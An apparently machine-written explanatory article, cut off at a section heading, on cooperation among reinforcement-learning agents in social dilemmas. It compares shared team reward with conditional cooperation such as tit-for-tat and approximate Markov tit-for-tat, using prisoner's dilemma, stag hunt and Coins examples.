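# Conditional cooperation versus shared reward for learning agents with different owners

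## Social dilemmas, individual reward, team reward and tit-for-tat

A social dilemma is a situation, such as overfishing, in which each participant gains by defecting (taking advantage of the others), but all of them end up worse off if everyone defects. Software agents that learn by trial and error can face the same problem when they serve different people or firms, because each agent learns to do well for its own side. Researchers have tried two main remedies. One gives every agent a team reward, a training signal equal to the sum of all the agents' payoffs. The other leaves each agent its own payoff and relies on conditional cooperation, in which the agent cooperates only as long as its partner does. Comparing them takes some game theory, which usually starts with a game with two players and two moves.

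### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story of two prisoners, each invited to confess and so convict the other. The same dilemma can arise between two haulage firms that share a loading yard, where each firm has an agent that books bays. Each agent can release bays its firm does not need (cooperate) or hold on to them (defect). In each cell below, the first number is the payoff to the agent choosing the row.

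| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Agent defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the partner cooperates, defecting earns 4 and cooperating earns 3. If the partner defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting earns more in both cases, so both agents defect and each earns 1 instead of the 3 they would get if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither agent can gain by changing only its own choice.

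Game theorists label the four payoffs R (reward for mutual cooperation, here 3), P (punishment for mutual defection, 1), T (temptation to defect on a cooperator, 4) and S (the "sucker" payoff of the lone cooperator, 0). *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) uses the same four numbers and sets out what makes such a game a social dilemma. Mutual cooperation must beat mutual defection (R > P), being exploited (R > S) and taking turns at exploiting each other (2R > T + S, here 6 > 4). Players must also have a motive to defect, which can be greed (T > R), fear (P > S) or both. The prisoner's dilemma contains both, so reassurance alone does not solve it, because an agent certain of its partner's cooperation still gains a point by defecting.

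### Learning agents and Markov games

Most agents in this field are trained with reinforcement learning. An agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and enters a new state. Over many repetitions, it shifts towards the actions that bring more reward in the long run. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

A discount factor δ between 0 and 1 determines how much later rewards count towards long-run reward. A reward one step away is multiplied by δ, a reward two steps away by δ², and so on. With δ = 0.9, a reward of 3 per round forever has a discounted total of 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 + … = 30. The value function gives this total for any starting state, once the policies of all players are fixed. The Q-function gives the total if the agent first takes a particular action and everyone follows their policies afterwards. Against a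 partner that always cooperates, cooperating now and forever has a Q-value of 30, while defecting once and then returning to cooperation has a Q-value of 4 + 0.9 × 30 = 31, so a learner that compares the two will defect.

An agent does not know its Q-values at the start, so it estimates them. In Q-learning, the method Leibo and colleagues used, the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, receives reward *r*, lands in state *s′*, and then corrects its old estimate:

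Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + δ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The term in brackets is the difference between the agent's new estimate of the action's value (the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action) and its previous estimate. The learning rate α sets how much of that difference the agent corrects at each step. The formula has no term for other agents, so an independent learner treats its partner as part of the environment, and that environment keeps changing because the partner is learning too.

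A Markov game extends this picture to several players. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a separate reward function for each player, and a rule that gives the probabilities of the next state based on the current state and everyone's actions. The prisoner's dilemma is a Markov game with a single state. Most real situations have many states, and the available actions are no longer simply "cooperate" and "defect".

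*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) introduced Coins, a game that makes the difference easy to see. Two players, each with its own colour, move up, down, left or right on a five-by-five grid where coins of either colour appear from time to time. A player scores 1 point for stepping on any coin, but if the coin has the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. A coin therefore adds 1 to the joint total if the player of its colour takes it, and subtracts 1 if the other player does. Cooperation depends on whether a player leaves the other's coins alone over hundreds of steps when it could have taken them, not on any single action such as moving left.

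If both players grab everything and split the coins evenly, half of what each one takes belongs to the other, so each player's losses cancel its gains and both finish near zero. Lerer and Peysakhovich found this in practice. They trained one set of agents to maximise their own points, and these learned to collect coins of every colour. Another set, trained on the two players' summed points, learned to collect only their own colour. The literature calls the first behaviour the defecting policy, π^D, and the second the cooperative policy, π^C. They then played the trained policies against each other for 1,000 games per pairing. Two cooperative policies averaged 68 points each, and two defecting policies averaged 2. When a defecting policy met a cooperative one, it averaged 109 and its partner lost 56. These results form another prisoner's dilemma, with 68, 2, 109 and −56 in place of the 3,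 1, 4 and 0 in the table above.

Leibo and colleagues had used the same procedure to define a sequential social dilemma as a Markov game whose cooperative and defecting policies, played against each other, yield payoffs that satisfy the inequalities. They also stressed that cooperativeness comes in degrees. In their game Gathering, two players collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the rival. Firing earns no reward in itself, and a single shot does not make a player a defector, so the researchers measured how often a policy fired. After 40 million training steps, agents fired often where apples were scarce or a hit kept the rival out for long, and less where apples were plentiful. The experimenters chose the threshold between cooperative and defecting policies, and any strategy that punishes defection must also set one.

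Coins has stayed in use longer than the methods first tried on it. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) still uses the five-by-five board, with agents that learn about each other's reputations through a social network.

### Individual reward and team reward

The Coins experiment trains agents on either an individual reward, which is the agent's own payoff, or a team reward, which is the sum of all the agents' payoffs and is given to every agent. Team reward is also called full reward sharing. The prisoner's dilemma illustrates the effect of switching from individual to team reward.

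| Agent's move, partner's move | Individual reward | Team reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 6 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4 | 4 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 4 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 2 |

On the individual reward, defecting wins both comparisons. On the team reward, cooperating wins both, 6 to 4 and 4 to 2, and the dilemma is gone. Lerer and Peysakhovich describe training of this sort as equivalent to one "super-agent" controlling both players. (Designers can also mix the two signals, giving other agents' payoffs a smaller weight.)

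Whether a super-agent makes sense depends on who owns the agents. The owner, or principal, is the person or organisation that deploys an agent and whose interests it serves. If one haulage firm ran both booking agents, it would care only about their total reward, so the team reward would match its interest exactly. If the agents belonged to different firms, the team reward would match neither firm's interest. In the third row of the table, an agent that has learned from the team reward keeps cooperating with a defector because that gives a joint total of 4 rather than 2, even though its own firm gets 0.

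Training on the sum of rewards also requires a designer to know the other side's payoffs, which rival firms seldom publish. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) argue that assuming access to other agents' rewards is often unrealistic and implicitly adds cooperation to the setting. They place games with a common reward at one extreme and two-player games of pure conflict at the other, with general-sum games in between. Agents with different owners mostly face general-sum games, where an agent must also judge whether its partner's behaviour makes cooperation worthwhile or merely exploitable.

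### Tit-for-tat

In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs for a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Each program played every other one, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Axelrod sent the results to the entrants of a second, larger tournament, and tit-for-tat won that too.

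Axelrod put the success down to four properties, which Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, later took as design principles for learning agents:

- Nice: it starts by cooperating and is never the first to defect.
- Clear: a partner can easily work out what it is doing and adapt.
- Provokable: it answers a defection with a defection, so a partner cannot go on exploiting it.
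- Forgiving: once the partner cooperates again, so does it.

Tit-for-tat never outscores its partner, since it defects only after the partner has. It wins tournaments by scoring fairly well with nearly every partner.

Tit-for-tat's reputation has since slipped. Researchers staged new tournaments in 2004 and 2005, and in the one closest to Axelrod's original, tit-for-tat finished only fourteenth of fifty, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A strategy's score depends on which other strategies enter. Mistakes also lower tit-for-tat's score. If two tit-for-tat players each have a small chance of making the wrong move, one slip sets off a long run of alternating retaliation, and over a long game both average (3 + 1 + 4 + 0)/4 = 2 per round instead of 3. The usual fix is generosity, which means forgiving some defections. The economist Per Molander worked out what share of defections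 a player can forgive before less forgiving strategies start to profit from it. For the payoffs here, his formula gives two-thirds.

### Why defecting on tit-for-tat does not pay

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent gets a higher reward by defecting, whatever its partner does. Repetition can change this because the partner can respond to defection in later rounds. The discount factor δ is the weight an agent gives to reward in the next round relative to the current one, though it is often more natural to read it as the probability that there will be another round.

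An agent that cooperates with tit-for-tat earns 3 per round. If it defects once and then returns to cooperation, it earns 4 instead of 3 in that round, a gain of 1. In the next round, tit-for-tat defects while the agent cooperates, so the agent earns 0 instead of 3, a loss of 3δ after discounting by one round. Both then cooperate again. Defecting once therefore brings no net gain when 3δ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/3.

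The agent could also defect forever. It gains the same 1 now but then earns 1 instead of 3 in every later round, a loss of 2 each time. The discounted losses sum to 2δ/(1 − δ). They match or exceed the gain when 2δ ≥ 1 − δ, which is again δ ≥ 1/3.

Because tit-for-tat responds only to the agent's last move, no other schedule of defections does better than both a single defection and permanent defection. At δ = 1/3 the agent is indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and above that every plan to defect is worth less than steady cooperation. At δ = 0.9, steady cooperation is worth 30, a single defection 28.3 and permanent defection 13. A single defection was worth 31 against the partner that always cooperated.

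The two thresholds are equal here only because of the particular payoffs. In general, δ must be at least (T − R)/(R − S) to deter a single defection and at least (T − R)/(T − P) to deter permanent defection. With Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, these thresholds are 2/3 and 1/2, so tit-for-tat deters every deviation only when δ is at least 2/3.

The argument also requires that the players not know which round is last. If both know that round 100 is the last, a defection there can't be punished, so both defect. Then nothing done in round 99 can affect round 100, so they defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In experiments, people mostly ignore this logic until the last few rounds. Anyone deploying trained agents on a contract with a fixed expiry date has reason to ask whether the agents would do the same.

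### The folk theorem

The calculation illustrates a more general result, the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it long before anyone published it. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player can guarantee at least 1 per round by always defecting. Suppose the players settle on a pattern of play that gives both more than 1 on average, and each threatens to defect if the other departs from it. If they care enough about the future, the loss they expect from the other's defection outweighs any quick gain, so neither departs. Full cooperation is one such pattern. Swistak (2025), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, refers to "folk theorems" in the plural because different versions of the repeated game also have many equilibria.

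The theorem allows many equilibria, including ones in which players cooperate in half the rounds and ones in which they never cooperate. It therefore shows that self-interested players can sustain cooperation, but not whether they will find it. Lerer and Peysakhovich ran a small test, training agents on individual reward in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by self-play, in which an agent trains alongside a copy of itself. The games lasted 20 rounds on average. The agents could see the previous round's moves, and the first round began as if both had just cooperated, so tit-for-tat was among the policies they could have learned. Cooperation emerged reliably only when the researchers changed the payoffs so far that cooperating was the better move whatever the other agent did, which meant the game was no longer a dilemma.

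Threats also have to be worth carrying out. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake and the other retaliates, they take turns defecting, and the retaliator earns 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on. If it forgives the mistake instead, it earns 3 every round. Forgiving is better whenever δ exceeds 1/3, which is also the condition under which the threat deters defection. Tit-for-tat is therefore not subgame perfect, meaning that it is a best reply to itself only until someone defects by mistake.

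Applying this to Coins raises two further difficulties. First, players in the folk theorem usually punish in the next repetition of the game, but Lerer and Peysakhovich wanted an agent that plays one long game with an unknown partner, so it has to punish within that game. Second, the board in Coins shows where the players and coins are now but not who took what earlier, so a policy that sees only the current board cannot reward past restraint or punish past greed. Learned versions of tit-for-tat therefore need a memory of the partner's behaviour and a rule for deciding when it amounts to defection.

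## The case for a shared team reward

Supporters of team reward argue that separately trained agents struggle to cooperate at all. The folk theorem allows many equilibria, including permanent defection, and a learner can end up in any of them. With a team reward, the agents maximise one shared number. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that training then amounts to one learner solving one problem, so the usual convergence guarantees of reinforcement learning apply. Selfish self-play lacks these guarantees, so the two policies may never settle, or may settle on mutual defection.

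Their results in Coins fit this account, as do those from a second game, a version of the Atari game Pong in which scoring a point gives the scorer a reward of 1 and the other player a reward of -2. They repeated the training 18 times. Agents trained on individual reward competed for points, while those trained on team reward hit the ball gently back and forth so that nobody scored.

Shared reward also works without punishment. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, note that a strategy based on punishment fails when a partner can hide its defections. If agents share enough of their rewards, cooperating is the better move in the current round, whatever happens later. Agents therefore still cooperate in a game played only once. They also cooperate when both sides know which round is the last, a situation in which tit-for-tat breaks down.

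### How much weight on the partner is enough

An agent does not have to count its partner's payoff in full. Suppose it maximises its own payoff plus *w* times its partner's. Then *w* = 0 gives individual reward and *w* = 1 gives team reward. With the haulage firms' payoffs, the agent's training signal becomes:

| Agent's move, partner's move | Own payoff + *w* × partner's payoff |
|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 + 3*w* |
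| Defect, cooperate | 4 |
| Cooperate, defect | 4*w* |
| Defect, defect | 1 + *w* |

If the partner cooperates, cooperating is better when 3 + 3*w* > 4. If the partner defects, cooperating is better when 4*w* > 1 + *w*. Both conditions reduce to *w* > 1/3, so above that weight cooperation is dominant, meaning it is better whatever the partner does.

With other payoffs the two conditions can differ. Against a cooperator, *w* must exceed (T − R)/(R − S), and against a defector it must exceed (P − S)/(T − P). Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 give 2/3 and 1/4, so the agent needs a weight above 2/3. The first threshold is also the smallest discount factor at which tit-for-tat deters a single defection, because defecting against a cooperator lowers the partner's payoff by R − S. An agent with a weight on its partner counts that loss at once, multiplied by *w*, while an agent facing tit-for-tat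 suffers the same loss itself one round later, multiplied by δ.

Willis and colleagues reach the threshold in a different way. In their scheme, each of two players keeps a share of its own payoff and gives the rest to the other. With the payoffs above, cooperation is dominant when each player keeps less than three-quarters. At exactly three-quarters, the partner's payoff has a weight of one-quarter and the player's own has a weight of three-quarters, a ratio of 1/3. Multiplying every payoff by ten, or adding a constant to all of them, does not change the threshold.

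At *w* = 1 both agents receive the team-reward table's payoffs of 6, 4, 4 and 2, so they no longer differ in how they rank the outcomes.

### Solving the dilemma or replacing it

Whether that counts as solving the dilemma depends on the definition. Willis and colleagues call a social dilemma resolved when the actions that maximise the group's total are dominant for everyone. The haulage game meets this definition if both agents each use a weight above 1/3. Lerer and Peysakhovich instead say that an agent solves a dilemma if it has tit-for-tat's four properties when it meets an unknown partner. An agent that has learned only from team reward never retaliates against defection, so it doesn't meet their definition, however well it does with copies of itself.

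Willis and colleagues are also wary of changing only an agent's training signal. They argue that the source of the extra reward is often left unexplained, and that a self-interested agent may have no good reason to adopt the changed signal. Their own scheme changes the game itself by moving real payoffs between the players under a binding agreement.

The disagreement is about whose payoffs define the game. If two haulage firms train their booking agents on the sum of both firms' payoffs, the agents play a different game, but the firms still face the original one. If a single firm owns both agents, the dilemma arose only because someone scored them separately, so the objection that a shared reward replaces the game does not apply.

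### One prosocial agent in a stag hunt

A designer often controls only one of the agents, but team reward can still help in some games. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) showed this for the stag hunt in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*. Two players each choose between hunting a stag, which requires both players, and foraging, which is safe. In the basic version, each player gets 2 from a successful hunt and 1 from foraging. Peysakhovich and Lerer varied the payoff for hunting alone; the table uses an illustrative −2.

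| | Partner hunts | Partner forages |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent hunts** | 2, 2 | −2, 1 |
| **Agent forages** | 1, −2 | 1, 1 |

Joint hunting and joint foraging are both Nash equilibria. In the terms of the previous section, the game has fear, because an agent may end up hunting alone, but no greed, because nobody gains by abandoning a partner who hunts.

With these payoffs, a selfish agent hunts only if it thinks the probability that its partner will hunt is above 3/4. Two learners that start with lower estimates forage, see each other forage, and lower their estimates further. Now suppose one agent is prosocial, meaning that it gives its partner's payoff the same weight as its own. Hunting alone looks less bad to it, because the forager still earns 1, and foraging beside a hunter looks worse, because the hunter loses 2. Its threshold falls to 3/8. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that in any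 stag hunt of this form, the range of starting beliefs that leads to joint hunting grows as either player becomes more prosocial. If one player is prosocial enough, learning leads only to joint hunting.

In simulations of the two-player matrix game, having one prosocial agent worked almost as well as having two. The researchers also put five agents on a network, where each agent chose one action and played it against all its neighbours. A prosocial agent at the centre of a star-shaped network greatly raised the chance that everyone hunted, but one prosocial agent had little influence when every agent was connected to every other. In another game, five players chose how much effort to put into a project, and the lowest effort determined its success. The agents coordinated poorly even when all five were prosocial and the reward for success was high.

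They then trained neural-network agents in four more complex games, three on small grids and one adapted from Pong. Prosocial training improved payoffs in all four, but the benefit of making only one agent prosocial varied. In one grid game, ripe plants reward both players and young ones reward only the picker. If one agent waited for plants to ripen, the other easily learned to wait too. In a grid version of the stag hunt, the stag chases the nearest player. During early exploration, the chased agent usually ran into the stag alone and learned to avoid it, whether or not that agent was prosocial.

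One prosocial agent helps in a stag hunt because its selfish partner's best reply to a hunter is to hunt, which earns the partner 2 instead of 1. The partner only has to learn that the agent will hunt. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best reply to a reliable cooperator is to defect, which earns 4 instead of 3. A lone agent with a weight above 1/3 would therefore keep cooperating while its partner learned to defect, and its owner would earn 0 per round. Peysakhovich and Lerer give the same warning and recommend conditionally cooperative strategies for social dilemmas. They add that even in a stag hunt, an agent does better to play selfishly if its partner can't learn to hunt.

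### Lazy agents and value decomposition

Once one agent has learned something useful, a team reward can discourage another from learning, because the second agent's attempts lower the reward. This can happen even when every agent is on the same side. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, call this the lazy-agent problem and illustrate it with a two-player football team that learns from the number of goals it scores. One player happens to become the better shot. The team does worse on average when the weaker player shoots, so that player learns to stop shooting and never improves. They saw the problem in a simple experiment where one central learner controlled two agents.

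Convergence guarantees do not prevent this in practice. They assume that the learner tries every combination of actions often enough, and ten agents with five actions each have nearly ten million combinations at every step. Letting each agent learn separately from the team reward makes the search smaller but introduces spurious rewards. An agent may receive credit for something a teammate did out of its sight and then reinforce whatever it was doing at the time. Adding agents makes this worse, since less of the reward signal depends on what any one agent does.

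The general task is called credit assignment, which *LangMARL* (2026) defines as deriving a learning signal for each agent from one shared reward. Sunehag and colleagues' method, known as VDN, assumes that the team's Q-function is roughly a sum of one term per agent:

Q_team ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + Q₂(h₂, a₂) + …

Here *h* stands for what an agent has observed and done so far, and *a* for its action. Training compares the sum with the team reward that follows and passes the error back to every agent's network, so each network learns its own term without anyone specifying it. After training, each agent picks the action with the highest value in its own term. Because the total is a sum, these separate choices also maximise the total, so the agents can act without a central controller. In a set of small two-player maze games, value decomposition performed much better than central control or separate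 learning.

The team-reward version of the haulage game splits exactly in this way. If each agent adds 3 to the team's total by cooperating and 1 by defecting, the sums for two, one and no cooperators are 6, 4 and 2, which match the team rewards. Axelrod's payoffs give team totals of 6, 5 and 2, which no such sum can match. *QMIX* (2018) handles cases like this by replacing the sum with a more flexible function, which a neural network learns and can adjust to the state of the game. The only restriction is that the team value must never fall when an agent's own value rises. This ensures that the agents still make the best joint choice when each picks the action with the highest value of its own.

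That restriction limits the values QMIX can represent. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that each agent's ranking of its own actions must be the same whatever the other agents do. The stag hunt violates this condition. Under team reward, the totals in the table are 4 for joint hunting, 2 for joint foraging and −1 for a mismatch. Hunting is the better action when the other agent hunts and the worse one when it forages, so QMIX cannot represent these values accurately. The example also shows that team reward removes the conflict between the agents, but they still have to coordinate on one of two equilibria.

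Researchers still build on these methods. *SACHI* (2026) extends QMIX by letting agents exchange information before they estimate their values. *COSAC* (2026) keeps VDN's sum and estimates every agent's contribution with a single linear regression over a batch of runs. For teams of language models, *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) argues that QMIX's restriction is hard to justify because the effect of a message depends heavily on its context. It instead compares the team's result with an estimate of the result without a given agent's contribution, so that an agent cannot free-ride on its teammates' work. *HySTAR* (September 2026) still called credit assignment a central challenge.

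None of these methods measures what an agent earns for its owner. In the haulage example, VDN credits a cooperating agent with 3 even when its partner defects and its own firm gets nothing.

### Partial sharing and fairness

The threshold of 1/3 suggests that a team may not need full sharing. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, looked for the equivalent threshold in games with seven learning agents. Each agent kept a share of its reward and divided the rest equally among the other six, so keeping one-seventh is the same as team reward. The researchers started with agents that had learned to play selfishly and gradually increased sharing until the group's total reward stopped improving.

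In Commons Harvest, apples regrow only if the agents leave some on the ground. The total reward was 295 when agents kept 0.33 of their reward and 540 when they kept 0.29. In Clean Up, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and the total was highest when agents kept 0.25. Keeping 0.29 gives each other agent's reward 0.4 of the weight of the agent's own (*w* = 0.4), and keeping 0.25 gives it 0.5. Both weights are well below 1.

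When the researchers trained new agents that had previously only played alone, this partial sharing beat full team reward in both games. They suggest that giving an agent a larger stake in its own results may make credit assignment easier and laziness less likely. The evidence that agents do not need full sharing is fairly good, but the evidence that full sharing is worse is weaker, because somewhat more sharing did not significantly lower the totals in the original runs, which numbered five per setting. Sharing did not help at all in a third game, which turned out not to be a social dilemma.

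Idleness can also be good for the team rather than a failure of learning. In Commons Harvest, one agent playing alone collected more than seven agents did together, even after the seven had learned to share. Willis and colleagues observe that under something close to team reward, all seven would gain if one of them harvested and the other six stood in a corner. In Clean Up, one agent only cleaned, and its reward came from its share of the apples the others collected.

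Some designers want to avoid such lopsided arrangements. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, trained pairs of agents in a version of Clean Up where the cleaning tool failed half the time. With team reward, all ten runs ended with one agent cleaning and the other taking nearly all the apples. They replaced the sum with a formula that falls when rewards are unequal:

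u = (α · own^ρ + (1 − α) · other^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter α weights the agent's own reward. When ρ is 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted sum, and lower values penalise inequality more heavily. Wei and colleagues used α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. With these values, the score is 3 when both agents receive 3, but about 0.01 when the agent receives 4 and its partner receives 0.

Both agents cleaned in nine of the ten runs. The joint reward was 0.31 per step, compared with 0.18 with team reward, so in this case the fairer rule also produced more in total. But only two agents took part, and the researchers chose α and ρ after a preliminary search for settings that worked.

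Tuning of this kind can be fragile. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) tested inequity aversion, a related method that penalises an agent for earning more or less than others. In a two-player prisoner's dilemma, it failed to produce cooperation with either the original or the rescaled payoffs. Their own method, DRIVE, needs no such tuning. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected tells its neighbours its reward. Each neighbour replies with the difference between its own average reward and that figure, and both adjust their training signals by the difference. If a defector earns 4 from a partner that has been averaging 0, the difference is −4, so the defector trains on 0 and its partner on 4. When two cooperators have equal rewards, their training signals stay the same. Altmann and colleagues distinguish DRIVE from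 shared reward because no agent trains on a group total. DRIVE still depends on agents reporting their rewards honestly.

### Three objections and the single owner

Eccles and colleagues, who favour reciprocity, raised three objections to training every agent on the collective reward. The first is the lazy-agent problem. The second is that selfish learners can join the group and benefit from its contributions without making their own, much as the defecting policy did when it met the cooperative one in Coins. The third is that in many real situations, agents have no direct access to other agents' rewards.

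One reply is that a single owner of all the agents faces only the lazy-agent problem. The owner decides how every agent learns, so no selfish learner can take advantage of the others, and it can record every agent's reward because it owns them all. Sunehag and colleagues had applications like these in mind, such as running the interacting parts of a factory. Value decomposition and partial sharing are both meant to address the lazy-agent problem. Neither fully solves it, but a firm that uses them gives up nothing to a rival.

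The reply holds only if the owner controls every agent that can affect the outcome. A haulage firm can train its own trucks on one shared reward for use in its own yard. If it sends the same trucks to a yard it shares with a competitor, they will meet agents that learn from a different reward, which the firm cannot see. Those agents will gain by keeping bays that the firm's trucks have learned to give up.

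## Judging a partner by its actions: approximate Markov tit-for-tat

A haulage firm that shares a yard with a competitor needs an agent that releases bays when the competitor does the same, and stops when the competitor holds on to its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat reciprocates by copying the partner's last move, but a yard or a game of Coins has no single move to copy. Lerer and Peysakhovich proposed a substitute in 2017, revised it in 2018 and called it approximate Markov tit-for-tat, or amTFT. The agent learns a cooperative and a defecting way of playing before the game. During the game it cooperates, keeps a running estimate of how much the partner has gained by not cooperating, and defects for a while when that total gets too high.

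The running total gives the agent memory, which a policy that sees only the current board lacks. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (2026), a policy that ignores history can sustain only mutual defection even in a game as simple as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, while one bit of memory is enough for tit-for-tat. An amTFT agent stores the partner's running total and the number of punishment steps left.

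### Two policies trained in advance

The designer needs a simulator of the game and trains agents in it by self-play, once on team reward to get π^C and once on individual reward to get π^D, as in the Coins experiment. Training stops before the real game, where the agent only chooses which of the two policies to follow.

In this recipe, the designer writes reciprocity in as a fixed rule instead of relying on selfish learners to discover it, which they had failed to do in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The agent learns what cooperation and defection look like in a game with thousands of board positions.

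### The partner's debit

At each step the agent sees what the partner did and compares it with what π^C would have done in the partner's place. The difference in value to the partner is its debit for that step:

debit = Q(s, action taken) − Q(s, cooperative action)

Here Q is the partner's Q-value when both players follow π^C afterwards. In the haulage game with δ = 0.9, Q is 31 for defection and 30 for cooperation, so the debit is 1. In Coins, a blue partner that takes a red coin gains a point it would have forgone by cooperating. Its debit is about 1, minus any loss from ending up in a worse position for the next blue coin.

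The agent adds up these debits. Let V(s) be what the partner would earn from state *s* onwards if both players cooperated. As long as the agent cooperates, an action's debit equals, on average, the reward it brings plus δV(next state) minus V(current state). If the debits are discounted like rewards and added over a whole game, each V in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. The sum is then the partner's actual earnings minus what it would have earned by cooperating throughout, so a partner can't hide a defection by spreading it over several steps that each look innocent. amTFT keeps an undiscounted running total, which is close to this sum when δ is near 1.

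Approximate Markov tit-for-tat tracks how much the partner gains by departing from π^C. A rule that treated every departure as a defection would often mistake cooperators for defectors. For example, a Coins player whose own coin is up and to the left can go up first or left first, and two well-trained cooperators may choose differently. Neither route earns the partner anything extra, so the debit is zero and the agent goes on cooperating. A clumsy partner that wanders before reaching its coin has a debit of zero or less. Learned policies also usually give probabilities of actions, so even an exact copy of π^C would often pick a different move from the one the agent expected.

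The measure counts only what the partner gains, not what the agent loses. A rival truck that blocks the gate without benefiting its own firm therefore adds nothing to its debit, whether its policy is hostile or merely bad. The amTFT strategy was designed for greedy partners, and the partner's gain is the right thing to measure for them because a punishment only has to take that gain away.

### How long to punish

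When the total passes a threshold T, the agent switches to π^D for *k* steps, clears the debit and returns to π^C. It chooses *k* so that the punishment costs the partner more than it gained:

V(both play π^C) − V(both play π^D for *k* steps, then π^C) > debit

Both values are the partner's. The printed rule for *k* in Lerer and Peysakhovich's paper has them reversed, which would make the difference negative, but the proof has them in the order given here.

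In the haulage game, a partner gains 1 by defecting once and loses 2 in each round of punishment, when it earns 1 instead of 3. One round of punishment can therefore be enough to deter defection. At δ = 0.9, defecting once and then being punished for one round is worth 4 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 30 = 29.2, against 30 for steady cooperation.

Deterring a less patient partner takes a longer punishment, because the partner gains from defecting immediately but is punished later. The table gives the discount factor above which a single defection leaves the partner worse off, assuming the agent punishes every defection.

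| Length of punishment | Haulage payoffs (4, 3, 1, 0) | Axelrod's payoffs (5, 3, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 0.50 | never enough |
| 2 rounds | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| 3 rounds | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Permanent | 0.33 | 0.50 |

With Axelrod's payoffs, a partner gains 2 by defecting and loses 2 in a punished round, so one round of punishment is not quite enough to deter it, however patient it is. Ordinary tit-for-tat also punishes for one round, yet it works with these payoffs once δ reaches 2/3, because it responds to the partner's moves even during the punishment. To restore cooperation, a defector has to cooperate while tit-for-tat defects, and earns 0 for that round. An amTFT agent returns to cooperation after *k* steps whatever the partner does, so the partner can defect during the punishment and earn 1 per round.

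Unlike tit-for-tat, amTFT can punish a defection for more than one round. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* shows that, with Axelrod's payoffs and δ = 0.6, the best reply to tit-for-tat is to alternate between defecting and cooperating. This is worth 7.81 in total, compared with 7.5 for steady cooperation. If an amTFT agent punished for three rounds, the same partner would do better by cooperating steadily.

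A designer who does not know how patient the partner is might choose longer punishments to be safe. But the agent also earns 1 instead of 3 in every punished round, so its own firm loses more from each false alarm when punishments are long.

*Foolproof Cooperative Learning* (Jacq, Perolat and colleagues, 2019) uses a simpler rule for agents that play the same game repeatedly and care about their average score. The number of games to punish is the gain from defecting divided by the loss per punished game, rounded up. The haulage payoffs give 1/2, which rounds up to 1. Axelrod's payoffs give exactly 1, which is enough here because a defector scores 5 and then 1, averaging 3, the same as a cooperator. The paper's agents punish in later repetitions of the game, whereas amTFT has to punish within the game where the defection happened.

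Their agents also punish differently, by playing whatever lowers the defector's score most, while amTFT plays the selfish policy π^D. An amTFT agent loses little reward by playing π^D, since it is a good reply to a partner that is defecting anyway. Minimizing the defector's score can do more damage per step, so the punishment can be shorter, but the agent may give up some of its own reward.

### What the threshold is for

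If T were zero, amTFT would have tit-for-tat's problem with mistakes. Suppose two amTFT agents meet in the haulage game and one of them wrongly detects a defection. It plays π^D for one round and earns 4 from a partner that is still cooperating. The partner records a debit of 1 and punishes in the next round. By then the first agent is cooperating again, so it records a debit too, and the two could keep taking turns punishing each other indefinitely.

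With T = 2, the partner records the debit of 1 but does not punish, and both continue to cooperate. In general, T should be larger than what an agent gains during one mistaken punishment, so longer punishments need a higher threshold.

A threshold of 2 also lets a partner defect twice without punishment. The third defection takes the total past 2, and the agent then has to punish the partner for long enough to outweigh a debit of 3. At δ = 0.9, one round of punishment takes 1.8 points from the partner and two take 3.42, so *k* is 2. A partner that stops after two defections keeps the 2 points it gained, while the agent's firm loses 3 points each time, 6 in all. If the total never resets, this loss happens only once, so in a long game a moderate threshold gives protection for a relatively small loss. The loss matters more in a short game.

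### Why cooperating becomes the partner's best reply

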